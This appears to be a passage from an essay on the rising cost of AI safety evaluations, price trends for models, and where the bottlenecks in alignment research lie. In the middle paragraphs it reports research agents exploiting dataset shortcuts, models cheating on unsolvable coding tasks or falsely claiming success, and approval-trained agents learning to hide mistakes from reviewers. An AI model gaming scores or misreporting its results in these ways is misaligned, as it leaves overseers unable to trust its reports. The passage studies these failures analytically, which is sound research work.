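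They measured the cost of tests, not the budgets of academic groups, and that cost depends heavily on the test. On the science test, which is multiple-choice, the median run cost 8 cents among models that offered the best value at some point. Eighteen times that would be $1.44. On the software test, the average cost stayed about the same, but running some models cost thousands of dollars. They left out newer tests of long documents and agents, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

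One full PaperBench evaluation, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. The post argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems. If only developers can afford reliable measurements, they end up checking their own work.

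Some of this expense comes from the way people run the tests. The post compares two agents on a set of web tasks. One cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while the other cost $171 and got 42%. The agents used different models and software, and a group that had tried both on a few tasks first could have saved most of the money. The post also points out that groups keep paying to repeat each other's runs because hardly anyone publishes full transcripts.

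Wen and colleagues argue instead that the bottleneck is designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting flaws in the score, since agents can now propose ideas and carry them out. Their own study of training a strong model with a weak teacher is good evidence for this, because the agents found shortcuts in its three datasets even though the researchers had taken care to remove them.

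On the maths problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the coding problems, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Neither trick used the weak teacher, although using it was the point of the exercise. Wen and colleagues ended up using only the third set, on people's preferences between chatbot replies, for the main search.

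More computing power would have given the agents more chances to exploit the maths and coding sets without fixing them. Chen and colleagues add that researchers have to choose new test tasks for each model, because the old ones are too easy for more capable models. Both teams acknowledge that they studied problems with a measurable score, and Wen and colleagues say that most of today's alignment research doesn't have one.

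Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry about research that has no such score. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety, where experts may not agree. They think people often misjudge those implications in systematic ways. An agent trained to win human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss.

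Another concern is that people may combine results from many studies as if their errors were independent. Suppose a group spends $200,000 on 500 small studies, all designed by one research agent and graded by one judge model. If the errors in any two studies have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 151, so the 500 studies carry as much information as three or four independent ones. The group might feel far more confident than it should. It would do better to run fewer studies with different agents, judges and methods.

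Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, though they cite developers' reports that on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. But they argue that alignment research can't depend on the usual way science corrects mistakes, in which other people repeat experiments and build on them, because a mistake may only come to light after a developer has released a dangerous system.

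That reply applies mainly to the paper's own case, in which developers are deciding whether a powerful new system is safe. When an outside group makes a mistake about a model already on sale, another group can often repeat the study for a few hundred dollars. The risk is greater when a study relies on unpublished transcripts or a model the developer has since retired.

The three positions fit different agendas. Gundlach and colleagues are right about searches for rare behaviour at every budget in the table, and about long audits and broad comparisons when a group has only $1,000. Wen and colleagues' account fits debate and sensitivity to wording, where a machine can grade the results but someone has to find questions or scenarios worth using. Bowkis and colleagues' concerns apply to preferences, induced misbehaviour and reading audit transcripts, where a judge model can label the replies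 consistently while everyone misunderstands what they show. For a group with $20,000, cost is the main obstacle in only one of the seven agendas.

### Whether falling prices will help

The price limit might matter less each year, since AI is quickly getting cheaper by some measures. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost.

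*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

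These figures track the lowest price of reaching a given score, and getting that price usually means switching to a newer model. Anyone who keeps using the same model saves much less. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked thousands of list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the improving quality of the models on the market, prices fell by about 40% a year in Zhu's main estimate, though they didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The 40% rate is much slower than the fall in the lowest price of reaching a given score, partly because it describes list prices across the market.

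A group paying for experiments would most like to know the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result on this, but the November revision withdraws it. One revised estimate shows the price rising and another shows it falling, and all are too uncertain to rule out no change. The main problem is that Zhu had only one round of token counts, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months as well. The data can't confirm or contradict Roodman's figure.

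By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of a fixed amount of computation falls tenfold, but the best model needs a hundred times as much computation to score slightly higher, a run on the best model costs ten times more.

A researcher studying the newest model therefore gains least from falling prices, which lower only the cost of her judge and research agents. She can't replace the model she studies with a cheaper one that has the same test score, because the two may behave very differently. She pays the list price, which is unlikely to change much while the model is on sale, and the next model may reason for longer.

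The table shows what this would mean for the standing sweep at list prices. It uses the lower end of each range from Gundlach and colleagues, and Zhu's 7% for models already on sale. It assumes that judging becomes five times cheaper in every case.

| Subject of the study | Cost now | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A method that researchers can test on any model as capable as Opus 5.5 | $5,800 | $1,160 |
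| Opus 5.5 itself | $5,800 | $4,380 |
| Whichever model is strongest at the time | $5,800 | $13,480 |

The last figure is the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues analysed only five to seven record-setting models per test, and their data end in November 2025. Prices for top models have since fallen a little. *OpenRUA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that control robots, records that Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens on 20 September. Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less.

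Long conversations became even cheaper, because the price of rereading cached text fell from 50 cents to 20 cents per million tokens. If both models write the same amount and the surcharge for storing text is the same, a 40-turn conversation cost $1.14 on Opus 5 and costs 76 cents on Opus 5.5. A group that audits each new Opus model would have saved a third by waiting two months, but most of that saving would disappear if the new model reasoned for twice as long.

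Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that a thorough study of a new capability is expensive today, while the capability itself will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. A safety research group that waits for the price to drop will therefore get its results at about the time the capability has spread. If a group can't wait, it could prepare on cheap models and save most of its money for the weeks after a major release.
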